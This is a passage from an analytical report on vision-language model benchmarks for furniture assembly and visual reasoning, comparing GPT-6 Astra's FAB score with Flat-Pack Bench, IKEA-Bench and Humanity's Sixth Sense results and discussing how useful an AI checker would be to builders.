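GPT-6 Astra's 80% seems high compared with results from two academic benchmarks from spring 2026 that also use IKEA furniture. In *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the best model answered 41% of questions about assembly videos correctly, while students answered 94% correctly. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) introduced IKEA-Bench. The best model on that benchmark could tell whether a video clip matched a drawing 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

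Both benchmarks take their material from *IKEA Manuals at Work*, a 2024 dataset that links manuals to 3D models and internet videos. It covers 36 products and 98 videos, and it records when each manual step begins and ends in a video, which let Liu and colleagues pair clips with drawings. The dataset is less suited to questions about single parts, because it outlines only the pieces that someone is about to join and treats parts already joined as one piece. Chetan and colleagues therefore outlined the individual parts by hand in 343 frames and noted which parts join and when.

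### Following parts through a video

Flat-Pack Bench has 602 multiple-choice questions about 50 videos. The furniture has seven parts on average. With each question, a model receives the video and one or two of its frames, in which coloured outlines and numbers mark the parts. The parts are numbered because a phrase like "the left leg" is ambiguous when a chair is lying on its face.

There are four types of question. For a video of someone building a chair from a seat, a backrest and four legs, they might look like this:

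- Mating: are parts 2 and 5 joined in the finished chair?
- Temporal localization: the marked frame shows the seat with two legs on. Which part comes next?
- Temporal ordering: which of these four lists gives the order in which the legs and backrest joined the seat?
- Tracking: two frames from different moments number the parts differently. Which part in the later frame is part 3 in the earlier one?

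The table gives the scores of InternVL3-78B, the open-weight model that came first, and OpenAI's GPT-5, the best of the proprietary models.

| Question type | Questions | Random guessing | InternVL3-78B | GPT-5 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mating | 87 | 33% | 34% | 49% | 98% |
| Temporal localization | 103 | 25% | 40% | 53% | 93% |
| Temporal ordering | 155 | 25% | 44% | 41% | 94% |
| Tracking | 257 | 25% | 42% | 26% | 94% |
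| All | 602 | 26% | 41% | 38% | 94% |

GPT-5 did no better on tracking than a random guesser would, and tracking makes up 43% of the benchmark.

The students' 94% is a high standard. Three computer science students answered each question, and their majority answer counted. When Chetan and colleagues gave 186 of the questions to paid online workers, again taking the majority answer, the workers got 73%, while the students got 99% on the same questions. So the videos contain the answers, but finding them takes more care than many people will give to an online task.

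InternVL3-78B's lead over GPT-5 is less certain than it appears in the main table, which gives each model's best result from up to six ways of presenting the video and the marked frames. The researchers tested InternVL3-78B in all six ways but GPT-5 in only one, because of the cost. In that set-up, GPT-5 was slightly ahead, at 37.7% to 36.9%.

The 95% confidence intervals also overlap, running from 36% to 46% for InternVL3-78B and from 33% to 43% for GPT-5. Chetan and colleagues computed them by resampling whole videos, which accounts for correlation between questions about the same video. The widths imply a correlation of roughly 0.05, about half the value used earlier to widen FAB's intervals.

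To test how much models use the video, the researchers removed it and left only the marked frames. The students' accuracy fell to 43%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, fell from 40% to 31%, but the whole loss came from tracking questions. It did equally well on ordering and slightly better on the other two types. Apparently it had been answering many questions from a single frame and a general idea of how chairs fit together. InternVL3-78B lost accuracy on all four types, so it had been relying more on the video.

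Even the part numbers gave clues to the right answers, which tended to list them in a recognisable pattern. When the researchers shuffled the numbers in the version without video, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score on ordering questions dropped from 41% to about 36%. The pattern was there even though people had written every question by hand, specifically to avoid shortcuts.

### Matching drawings to clips

IKEA-Bench is closer to FAB because most of its questions require a model to compare a wordless drawing with real furniture. Liu and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models and two of Google's Gemini models on its 1,623 questions, which cover 29 products. The clips have only four to eight frames, all from a single step. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on all six tasks.

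| Task | What the model has to do | Questions | Random guessing | Gemini 3 Flash | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step recognition | Pick the drawing that matches a clip | 320 | 25% | 65% | 54% |
| Action verification | Decide whether a clip matches one drawing | 350 | 50% | 69% | 37% |
| Progress tracking | Find the clip's step in the full manual | 334 | 25% | 66% | 54% |
| Next-step prediction | Pick the drawing for the step after the clip | 204 | 25% | 43% | 24% |
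| Video discrimination | Decide whether two clips show the same step | 350 | 50% | 71% | 42% |
| Instruction comprehension | Put three shuffled drawings in order | 65 | 25% | 82% | 75% |

The last column makes tasks with different guessing rates comparable. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, the share it knows is

(score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

For action verification, the chance-corrected score is (0.69 − 0.50) / 0.50, or a little over a third. This correction simplifies by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, but the raw scores would be more misleading.

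The wrong options come from neighbouring steps, which makes them hard to rule out. In one drawing a leg stands beside the seat, and in the next the same leg is screwed on. A model that only checks which parts are present can't choose between the two drawings.

Action verification is the task most like FAB, since the model has to judge whether real furniture agrees with the manual. Seven of the open-weight models scored below 52%, while always answering "no" would have scored 53%. But the clips aren't known to contain assembly mistakes. A mismatch means the drawing belongs to the step before or after, so the task never requires a model to notice an error such as a shelf fitted back to front. Liu and colleagues leave error detection to future work.

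They tested the open-weight models with three versions of the material: the drawings alone, the drawings with a written description of each, and the descriptions alone. When descriptions replaced the drawings, the average score for putting steps in order rose by 24 points, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, went from 71% to 95%. These models can evidently work out the sequence of a build once they are told what the drawings show.

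Another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the descriptions from the drawings, one at a time. Of the 132 descriptions, 127 agreed fully with the dataset's records of parts and joints. The researchers traced the discrepancies in the other five to faults in the dataset, such as blank images. So at least one model from early 2026, which wasn't among the 19 tested, could read IKEA's drawings well.

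Text did not help with matching, however. On step recognition, the average score fell by 3 points when descriptions were added to the drawings and by 5 when descriptions replaced the drawings. Models still had to compare a written description of, say, a screwed-on leg with a clip of one, and they handled the clips poorly. Eleven of the 17 open-weight models scored below 53% at telling whether two clips showed the same step.

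### Where the match fails inside a model

To find out why, Liu and colleagues examined the internal vectors of four open-weight models with about eight billion parameters each. For each of 113 assembly steps, they averaged the image-patch vectors described earlier to get one vector for the step's drawing and one for its clip.

They then measured whether the two sets of vectors have the same arrangement. If the drawings for steps 3 and 4 lie close together, do the clips for steps 3 and 4 lie close together too? The measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is

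CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X holds the drawing vectors and Y the clip vectors, one row per step, with each set's average subtracted. The double bars give the overall size of a matrix. A value of 1 means the arrangements are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The four models scored between 0.001 and 0.101 before the conversion into the language model's format, and at most 0.235 after it.

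A search test gave a similar result. For each drawing, the researchers searched 2,546 frames for the most similar ones. The ten nearest included a frame from the right step 8% to 15% of the time. Ten frames picked at random would include one about 8% of the time, since each step has about 23 frames.

Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the trouble starts in the part of the model that encodes images and that no later reasoning can repair it. Qwen3-VL-8B had the lowest CKA of the four, at 0.001, yet it picked the right drawing 53% of the time, twice the guessing rate, so its later layers must have recovered some of the match. Averaging an image's patches also discards most of the information about where things are, and position is often what distinguishes one step from the next. The CKA figures are also in some doubt, because Liu and colleagues' project page gives 0.43 to 0.58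 for the same measure before the conversion.

The evidence on why text interferes is better. A language model's attention weights set how much each input token contributes to the next calculation. When Qwen3-VL-8B had only pictures, 8.1% of the attention behind its answer went to the drawings and 5.0% to the video clip. With text descriptions added, these shares fell to 3.9% and 3.3%, as the model relied more on the text and less on the pictures it was supposed to compare.

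### Judging a build and specifying one

FAB requires only the kind of judgement you make when you see that a cupboard door hangs crooked, without measuring the angle. A machine that fits the door, such as a robot arm, needs measurements.

Jing, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *AssemLM*, trained a small model to output the pose of the moving piece, which means its position and rotation. The model receives pictures of the object before and after a step, a written instruction, and a cloud of 3D points for each of the two pieces. Three numbers give the position and six give the rotation. The model doesn't use ordinary angles for rotation because they jump at a full turn, so 359 degrees and 0 degrees are far apart as numbers even though they describe almost the same rotation.

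Each number can take 201 values, so there are about eight million possible positions, not counting rotation. The faulty shelf in the earlier worked example had only 15 possible answers. Lucky guesses therefore hardly matter here, though they make every other score in this section harder to interpret.

General-purpose models did badly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 never succeeded with ten kinds of everyday object, including cups, plugs and keys. Its highest success rate was 42%, with nuts. AssemLM succeeded every time with cups and plugs and 90% of the time with keys, and its average position error for cups was a twentieth of GPT-5.2's. The comparison favors AssemLM, which has a component built for 3D points and trained on a dataset made for this task. Still, the results show that GPT-5.2's general ability didn't carry over to placing objects exactly.

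Tests with toy bricks gave similar results. In *Brick-Composer* (2026), a step counted as correct only if the model chose the right brick and placed it accurately. Models without special training got almost no steps right. Training raised the average success rate to 15%, with a peak of 42%. *AssemState* (October 2026) used furniture manuals and general-purpose models without extra training. Its method was much better at working out which parts go together and in what order, but placing parts precisely enough for their surfaces to meet remained unsolved.

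However, models are improving quickly at computer-aided design (CAD), a related task. *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 with tools on a CAD benchmark, up from 0.444 for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The tasks include rebuilding parts and assemblies from engineering drawings. These drawings usually state dimensions, which IKEA's don't, so the result is weak evidence of how well models can place a shelf using a wordless manual. But given this progress, GPT-5.2's zeros are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

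### How 41% and 80% can both be true

Much of the conflict disappears when we compare models from the same period. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 38% on Flat-Pack Bench, or about 15% after correcting for guessing. The leading model in November 2025 scored 28% on FAB. So the models of late 2025 did badly on both tests, and the 80% score came from a model released about a year after GPT-5.

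Newer models do clearly better on some of the academic tasks, but not all. On step recognition in IKEA-Bench, three successive generations of Qwen models of similar size scored 49%, 53% and 58%. On Flat-Pack Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33% and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro 32% in the same set-up. That is only one pair of models, but it is a reason not to assume that GPT-6 Astra would do well on Flat-Pack Bench too.

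Both research groups tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on videos from the same dataset, so their results can also be compared for a single model. Its score, corrected for guessing, was about 9% on Flat-Pack Bench and 50% on IKEA-Bench's step recognition. A gap that wide must come mostly from the tasks and how the researchers presented them, but these differ in several ways at once. Flat-Pack Bench has long videos, numbered parts and handwritten questions, while the IKEA-Bench clips are already cut to the right step.

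Tracking is the easiest of these differences to isolate. FAB doesn't test it, since a model judges one photo at a time. Without the tracking questions, GPT-5's score on Flat-Pack Bench rises from 38% to 47%, and InternVL3-78B's falls slightly, to 40%. Tracking could therefore explain perhaps ten points of the gap between scores on the two benchmarks, and for some models none of it.

The problem is also hard with still photos. Chetan and colleagues showed single frames to Qwen2.5-VL-32B and asked 1,500 times whether two parts were joined as they would be in the finished furniture. The correct answer was "yes" half the time. The model recognised only 53% of the real joints, though it was right about 76% of the pairs that weren't joined. With a more careful definition of "connected" in the question, the share of joints it recognised fell to 41%. In FAB, a model with this weakness would report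 many mistakes in a correct build.

The researchers also had people review 200 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers along with summaries of its reasoning. In one answer, the model had mixed up a chair's front and back legs. About half the errors involved losing track of a part as it moved or getting the order of events wrong, neither of which can happen with one photo. Most of the rest were failures to identify the right part, which can also happen with one photo. The breakdown is approximate, because Gemini sorted the reviewers' comments into categories and a model's summary of its reasoning may not give the real cause of an error.

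The scoring format favors Flat-Pack Bench. A model can get about a quarter of the points there by guessing, because the questions are multiple choice, while on FAB it has to name the mistake itself. If every FAB build is faulty, as DoNews reports, guessing earns very little. The scoring format therefore can't explain why the Flat-Pack Bench figure is lower, unless Epoch AI marks very generously.

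Image quality and time to reason may matter, but there is little evidence on either. Chetan and colleagues shrank every frame to 640 by 480 pixels, far smaller than an ordinary phone photo. InternVL3-78B received only 32 frames per video, or one every 11 seconds for a video of average length, so it could easily have missed the moment when two parts met. GPT-5 received up to 499 frames but scored no higher.

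Liu and colleagues told models to answer first and explain afterwards, and limited the Gemini models to 256 tokens of output, whereas GPT-6 Astra typically spent about three minutes on a photo. On Flat-Pack Bench, asking Qwen2.5-VL-72B to explain its answer step by step lowered its score by a point, and versions of Qwen3-VL trained to reason did better than the ordinary versions at two sizes and worse at a third. Reasoning may help only once a model identifies the parts correctly. If so, GPT-6 Astra could benefit from it even though these models didn't consistently.

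Running GPT-6 Astra on both academic benchmarks would be the direct way to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task. The newest proprietary model tested in either paper is Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone can download IKEA-Bench and run it with three commands, and the code for Flat-Pack Bench is also public. However, a model trained after spring 2026 may have seen the questions and answers. Renumbering the parts in Flat-Pack Bench would guard against this, because a memorised answer such as "part 3" would then be wrong.

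## Whether the gain extends to other visual tasks

gen-ai.news takes the rise on FAB as a sign of progress in spatial and visual reasoning, and calls the benchmark a useful proxy for real-world spatial problem-solving. If that is right, GPT-6 Astra should also do well on pictures that have nothing to do with furniture. So far the evidence is mixed. On Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS), a benchmark that the AI startups Scale AI and Elorian released in autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra beat 24 other models but got only 53.6% of the questions right. People got 93.1%.

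### What Humanity's Sixth Sense asks

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions meant to test what people infer from a scene without working it out step by step. The questions cover 288 images and 234 silent video clips, and each is about something the scene implies but doesn't show. Some are about what just happened or will happen next, and others are about what fits, what is within reach or what someone else can see. The rest are about people's intentions and social roles, or a pattern in the scene.

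GPT-6 Astra got both of these wrong:

- A photo shows a shelf of books with a separator. Would two more volumes of the *Brooklyn Law Review* fit in front of the separator? The model said no, because the last book almost touches it. The correct answer is yes, since pushing the books into a more upright position would free enough space.
- A photo shows a Walmart storefront and a stop sign. If the letter T fell straight down from the store's sign, would it land on the stop sign? The model said yes, because the two are vertically aligned. The correct answer is no, and the model probably mistook alignment in the picture for alignment in space.

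In FAB, the manual shows what the correct assembly looks like. The bookshelf photo comes with no such guide, so the model has to know that leaning books take up more room than upright ones and think of straightening them. A model could be very good at comparing a picture with a drawing and still miss this.

The two tests also tend to use different kinds of question. Guo and colleagues rejected any question that a sharp close-up would answer, so they might well have rejected one about the reversed shelf in the earlier worked example, whose brown edge faces the room. HSS therefore leaves out much of what FAB probably tests, and a score of 53.6% on HSS is compatible with 80% on FAB.

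The selection also helped the 20 people who took the test score well, because reviewers kept a question only if they all agreed on the answer. Of 3,466 draft questions, 522 remained. A few of their answers still seem debatable. One question asks what caused a pile of debris. The reference answer is that the image doesn't show the cause, while GPT-6 Astra answered that it was an earthquake.

Models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 checks each answer against a list of required facts. An answer fails if it lacks any of them. This grading seems reliable, since two AI judges from other companies gave the same ranking of the five models they regraded.

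### Where the models go wrong

GPT-6 Astra's score has a margin of error of about four points either way. The next-highest scores were 46.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 44.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Kimi K3 scored 25.5%, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's result, which partly supports DoNews' remark that visual reasoning is a weak point. But not all Chinese models share this weakness. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 33.0%, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026 that scored 30.0%.

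To check that the questions require visual input, Guo and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra without the images and videos. Its score fell to 6.6%, and most of that came from lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. The same check would be useful for FAB. A model given the manual but no photo can only guess at a likely mistake, so its score would show how much of a model's FAB score guessing can account for.

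Claude Opus 5 also sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. The most common causes were missing the detail that decides the answer (21%) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%). On still images, the most common were misreading which way something faces (18%), misjudging size or fit (16%), and mistaking an overlap in the picture for alignment in space (15%). All of these could also spoil a judgement about half-built furniture. The breakdown is rough because Claude Opus 5 worked from the question and the two answers, without the image.

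GPT-6 Astra is the best model at finding furniture mistakes and has the overall lead, but it did poorly on the 27 questions about what a person or object can reach, such as whether someone could touch a lamp post. It got six right, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 16. The sample is small, but GPT-6 Astra got only six or seven right at every level of reasoning effort, so one unlucky run doesn't explain the low score.

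Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, views the same results more favourably. Many people expected visual reasoning to require special systems that build a 2D or 3D model of the world, and Clark finds it more interesting that general-purpose language models do this well without such systems. That is a fair reading of the overall score, but the depth errors suggest a less favourable one, since you would expect them from a system that handles flat images well but depth badly.

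AI agents have the same difficulty when they rebuild a scene in 3D. In a test called LEGO-Anything, an agent turns a photo into code for Blender, a 3D graphics program. GPT-6 Astra came first with a reconstruction accuracy of up to 53%, according to Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA construisent des scènes 3D à partir de photos* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Decoder. All the agents were barely better than chance at judging whether their own geometry was right.

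That result seems inconsistent with FAB, where the same model judges well whether a physical object matches a drawing. Perhaps the mistakes in FAB are larger. A reversed panel is wrong by half a turn, while a reconstructed table may be wrong by a few centimetres. Or models may judge their own work less strictly than other people's. A score of 80% on FAB doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra can check 3D work in general.

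Models have also trailed people at drawing floor plans. In Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an agent draws an apartment's floor plan from photos. A score of 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect, and people scored about 0.59 on some of the apartments. LLM Reference's *Blueprint-Bench 2* lists Claude Fable 5 at 38.6 in June 2026. If that means 0.386 on the same scale, it is about two thirds of the human score. The scoring accepts a mirror image of the correct plan, whereas a builder would have to take apart a bookcase assembled in mirror image.

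### How fast other visual scores are rising

A low score can still be rising quickly. Guo and colleagues didn't test any of the models likely to have led FAB in November 2025, so HSS has no score to compare with the 28%. It does cover several generations of models from 2026. The table compares the oldest and newest versions tested in six families and gives the average number of reasoning tokens each used per question.

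| Family | Oldest version | Newest version | Reasoning tokens, oldest to newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 23.5% (4.8) | 44.6% (5.5) | 2,416 to 1,496 |
| GPT Sol | 30.0% (5.6) | 46.6% (6.1) | 3,630 to 2,298 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 24.5% (1.2) | 37.4% (1.3) | 3,640 to 6,278 |
| Gemini Flash | 32.6% (3.5) | 41.6% (3.8) | 2,456 to 10,407 |
| Claude Fable | 34.5% (5) | 40.8% (5.1) | 3,880 to 3,478 |
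| GPT Luna | 21.6% (5.6) | 21.0% (6) | 5,146 to 3,993 |

Five of the six families improved, by between 6 and 21 points, and the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was larger, at almost 24 points. So models got better at visual tasks unrelated to furniture in the same months that the FAB record rose. This is the best evidence that the rise on FAB reflects a broader advance, although GPT Luna shows that a new version doesn't always bring one.

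The size of the gain depends heavily on the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. The gain between the same two models is only seven points here, though GPT-6 Astra also took about half the time. On the CAD benchmark mentioned earlier, Claude Fable's score nearly doubled from one version to the next.

### Zooming, cropping and longer reasoning

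At least five causes could explain why the FAB score rose so much, and several may have acted together. The HSS experiments provide direct evidence on two of them, because Guo and colleagues changed how a model worked through the questions without changing the model or the questions.

One possible explanation is that newer models can enlarge part of a photo and look again. If this explains the rise, GPT-6 Astra should score much lower without the tools, mainly on photos where the mistake is small. Guo and colleagues did the reverse and added tools to four models by running them inside Claude Code and Codex. These programs let a model run commands, which it can use to crop and enlarge images or extract video frames. The table gives the results on 388 of the questions.

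| Model and program | Single call | With tools | Reasoning tokens with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% | 43,764 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% | 42,237 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% | 6,541 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% | 2,040 |

Every model improved, but the Claude models also used 12 to 14 times as many reasoning tokens as before, so their gains can't be attributed to the tools alone. The Codex runs are a cleaner comparison because their reasoning tokens at most doubled, and they suggest that the tools add five to eight points.

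The types of error that became rarer fit the explanation. Across the four pairs, cases where a model missed a decisive detail fell from 154 to 110, and errors about which way something faces fell from 117 to 93. Errors about depth hardly changed (102 to 101), which also fits, since enlarging a photo gives the model more pixels of the same flat view.

In one case, using tools led to a worse result. The question was where a hanging light bulb would land, relative to a man's body, if it fell. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered "behind him" in all three attempts without tools. With tools, it enlarged the bulb and the man's head, measured their positions in pixels and drew a vertical line down the photo. The line passed through the head, so the model concluded that the bulb would land there. It had considered that the bulb might hang some way behind the man, but it relied on the measurement.

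On this evidence, zooming could explain part of FAB's rise but probably not most of it. Even Claude Opus 5's 20-point gain, which includes the effect of much longer reasoning, is well short of the 52-point rise. Zooming may help more on FAB, however, because HSS excludes questions that a close-up would settle. It is also unclear whether Epoch AI gave the models tools for zooming.

The other cause the researchers tested is longer reasoning. If it explains the gain, a model's score should rise when it has more time to think, and newer models should do better largely because they think longer. The first prediction partly held. Averaged over all the questions, GPT-6 Astra gained about 11 points on HSS between the lowest and highest effort settings, Claude Opus 5.5 about six, and Gemini 3.8 Flash about three. But more effort sometimes lowered scores. On 50 questions about past events, GPT-6 Astra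 dropped from 64% to 50% when the researchers raised the setting from "high" to the next level, though the difference is only seven questions.

The second prediction fails for the OpenAI models. With both models at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored almost 24 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and used fewer reasoning tokens per question, averaging 2,896 compared with 3,630. GPT-6.1 Sol also improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, using even fewer tokens. The newer Claude models used fewer tokens than their predecessors too, although the researchers ran the newer models one effort setting lower. Only Gemini Flash and Muse Spark used more tokens as they improved.

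DoNews reported that GPT-6 Astra was the fastest model on FAB, which suggests that the same was true there. Reasoning time may still matter, since 11 points is a sizeable gain, but newer models seem to accomplish more per minute of reasoning.

### Finer images, similar training and general improvement

The remaining causes are plausible, but the HSS experiments don't isolate any of them.

Newer models may accept larger images or lose less detail when they convert them into vectors. If so, shrinking the photos should push GPT-6 Astra's FAB score back towards 28%, and its advantage over the older model should be greatest where the mistake is only a few pixels wide. Guo and colleagues varied the number of frames each model received from a video, but not the size of the images. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 33.8% with 10 frames to 51.7% with 500, while three other models gained between six and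 nine points.

GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 3.5 points with 10 frames and by 15 points with 500, so its advantage on video comes largely from making better use of additional images. But additional frames show more moments, not finer detail, and FAB has only one photo per question. The experiment makes it more plausible that visual input matters, but it doesn't show that sharper input raised the FAB score.

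Training on similar tasks would produce a narrower gain. A model trained on thousands of computer-generated bookcases should do much better on FAB than its general ability implies, but lose much of that advantage on a half-built tent or bicycle. Such training can work, as it did in the toy-brick study described earlier. It is unknown whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on anything resembling furniture assembly.

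The HSS results make it unlikely that furniture practice fully explains the gain, because GPT-6 Astra also leads on newly written questions about fish, balloons and storefronts. The results don't rule out broader training on spatial problems, but that would be harder to call a distortion, since practice on many kinds of spatial problem is one way to improve at spatial reasoning.

If general improvement is the cause, scores should rise together across very different tasks, including those without pictures. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Their HSS scores are in the same order and almost evenly spaced, at 30.0%, 40.8% and 53.6%. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and progress is uneven even in text, since GPT-6 Astra is behind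 Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

Models have also become much better at finding mistakes in text. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured the share of errors that AI models catch in research papers evaluating public policies. It rose from around 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% in July 2026, about 18 months later. A model that has learned to check each claim in a paper may also check each joint of a bookcase more carefully.

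However, the dates suggest this wasn't the main obstacle. By February 2026, the best models were catching five in six of the errors in papers, while the best model of November 2025, just three months earlier, scored 28% on FAB. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ in difficulty, but it fits the IKEA-Bench finding that models put assembly steps in order much better when written descriptions replaced the drawings. Models of that period seem to have been better at reasoning about a build than at working out what the pictures showed.

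Epoch AI could test this by having a person describe each FAB photo and each manual step in words, without pointing out the mistake, and giving the older model only the text. A score near 80% would mean the older model could already do the reasoning, and the rise came mostly from better reading of images. If the score stayed near 30%, it would mean the newer model is mainly better at comparing the two descriptions.

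## From finding mistakes to helping someone build

A model's verdicts help someone assembling furniture only if they arrive in time and are right often enough to act on. gen-ai.news describes the ideal as a phone camera that flags mistakes as you make them. GPT-6 Astra takes about three minutes per photo, which is too slow for that, so gen-ai.news considers it closer to a tool for checking work you have already done.

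### Three minutes with a panel in your hands

Suppose you are building the low bookcase from the earlier worked example. You are holding the shelf above the gap between the side panels and want to know which edge should face up. If the answer takes three minutes, you will probably put the shelf down or guess and push it in. By the time the model replies, the photo you sent may no longer match the build.

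A slow answer matters less when you are checking a step you have finished. After step 6 you can take a photo and start step 7 while the model works, and if step 6 turns out to be wrong, you have only a few minutes' work to undo. Stopping for a three-minute answer after each of the 13 steps of a BILLY bookcase would add 39 minutes to the build, most of which you can avoid by carrying on. Waiting makes sense mainly before a step that is hard to reverse, such as nailing on the back panel or gluing a joint.

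Repairs often include a pause like this. DoNews describes FAB as a simulation of real situations such as repair and installation. Someone who has just put a vacuum cleaner back together can easily wait three minutes before switching it on, and a customer who has sent a photo to a shop's help desk can wait that long too. In both cases the work has already stopped, and a missed mistake could be much worse than the wait.

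Live guidance would need answers within perhaps ten seconds, 18 times faster than GPT-6 Astra's median. Faster chips could provide some of that speedup, and shortening the model's reasoning would provide more. But shorter reasoning would probably reduce accuracy, since the same model lost about 11 points on Humanity's Sixth Sense between the highest and lowest effort settings. A live assistant built on GPT-6 Astra might score well below 80%. It would also make far more judgements. Checking every ten seconds during a 40-minute build would require 240 judgements, and if the model wrongly reported a mistake in 1% of them, it would interrupt a flawless build two or three times.

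### When most warnings are wrong

Even at a slower pace, a checker that judges 80% of steps correctly can be wrong in most of its warnings. In a hypothetical example, not based on FAB results, a checker reviews 100 steps, 10 of which contain a mistake. It catches 8 of the 10 mistakes but also flags 18 of the 90 correct steps. It has judged 80 steps correctly, yet only 8 of its 26 warnings, or 31%, are right.

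This happens because correct steps outnumber faulty ones by nine to one, so a modest rate of false alarms produces more warnings than a high rate of detection. In the symbols used earlier for the FAB score, the share of warnings that are right is

f × d / (f × d + (1 − f) × (1 − a))

where f is the share of faulty steps, d the share of those detected and a the share of correct steps accepted. The table keeps d and a at 80% and changes only how often the builder goes wrong.

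| Faulty steps out of 100 | Mistakes caught | False alarms | Warnings that are right | Accepted steps that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 17% | 1% |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% | 3% |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% | 6% |
| 30 | 24 | 14 | 63% | 10% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 20% |

A careful builder would get mostly false alarms from this checker, but could rely on it when it accepts a step. If a builder gets half the steps wrong, the warnings would usually be right, but one in five accepted steps would be faulty.

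People can move to a lower row of the table by choosing when to ask. If a part won't fit, a mistake is much more likely than at a random step, so a warning deserves more trust. Someone who checks every step of a correct 13-step build would get 2.6 false alarms on average and have about a 95% chance of at least one. Asking only when something seems wrong makes sense if the checker has this false-alarm rate or is slow.

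The builder could reduce false alarms by photographing every flagged step again from another angle and acting only if the checker repeats its warning. If the two judgements were independent, 64% of the remaining warnings in the 10-mistake example would be right, up from 31%, though the checker would now catch only about six of the ten mistakes. In practice, a model that misreads a dark strip on a shelf once may well misread it again, so the gain would be smaller.

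A false alarm does less harm when the builder can check it quickly. If a model warns that "the bare edge of the shelf is facing the front," the builder can look for a second, see a white edge, and ignore the warning. A false warning that "the side panel is upside down" may send the builder back through the manual or lead them to take apart a sound joint. This is a practical reason to ask models for the location of an error, in addition to its value in scoring.

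FAB's overall score can't fill in the table for GPT-6 Astra, because it doesn't separate false alarms from missed mistakes.

### A chair from scrap wood

The artist and writer James Bridle has built furniture to an AI's design, a much bigger task for the AI than finding mistakes. In *Benchma(r)king*, an essay published in October, Bridle (2026) asks what AI could do if people used it for something useful and treated it more like a colleague. Bridle had already described the essay's chair project in a March 2024 blog post, *AI Chair 1.0* (2024), when the model was OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.

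Bridle listed some scrap wood left on a balcony, along with a saw, a drill, screws and wood glue, and asked for step-by-step instructions for a chair. The AI supplied the design and the order of work, and Bridle did the building by choice. The post describes the assistant Bridle hoped for as a smart carpenter's mate that would do some of the sums and make interesting suggestions but leave the fiddling and sanding to the human.

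The essay's complaint about the result is about the AI's lack of experience with chairs more than the joints. *Benchma(r)king* (Rowlands, 2026), a Longreads recommendation of the essay, quotes at length a passage in which Bridle compares the AI to someone who has read a lot about chairs but "never actually sat in one". Such a designer knows how a chair should look and how it holds a person up, but not how it feels to sit in it or live with it every day.

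Bridle had more ordinary trouble with a second chair, *AI Chair 1.1*. The model used for it, from the French company Mistral, gave instructions for attaching the seat that made no sense. It took more discussion to settle how the seat should be fixed, which way it should face and how various parts should connect. FAB tests these kinds of problem, but here the model had no manual to compare its answer with.

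Two chairs are enough to show that such errors happen and that a person with some carpentry skill can talk a model through them, but not how often the errors happen. They are also poor evidence about current models, since the first chair came about a year and a half before even the model that scored 28% on FAB. Bridle's complaint about comfort may apply for longer, because a model could match every board to its drawing without learning whether the chair is comfortable.

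Bridle's skill also matters to the outcome, because someone who can tell that an instruction makes no sense will question it. When Epoch's staff played the robot and followed instructions almost to the letter, the results were chaotic. A beginner may act more like the robot than like Bridle, so the people who most need a checker could be the least able to spot its mistakes.

A trial with users could measure whether an AI checker helps people build furniture. Researchers would randomly assign people to build the same product with the manual alone or with the manual and an AI checker. They would then record the mistakes left in the finished piece, the time taken, and the correct joints people took apart because of a false alarm. If 30% of builds normally ended with a mistake and the checker halved that rate, about 120 people in each group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the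 difference. Recruiting both beginners and experienced builders would show who benefits, but the trial would need more people.

### What it takes to turn the shelf round

Once the model has correctly identified that the shelf is back to front, somebody still has to fix it. They have to release the fasteners, pull the shelf out without chipping the foil, and turn it round. Then they have to line up both ends with their holes, hold the shelf in place, and tighten the screws enough to grip without stripping the chipboard. The model's answer doesn't include these steps, or details such as where to hold the board, how hard to pull, or how far to shift it when a peg misses its hole. A photo may not even show whether a screw is tight.

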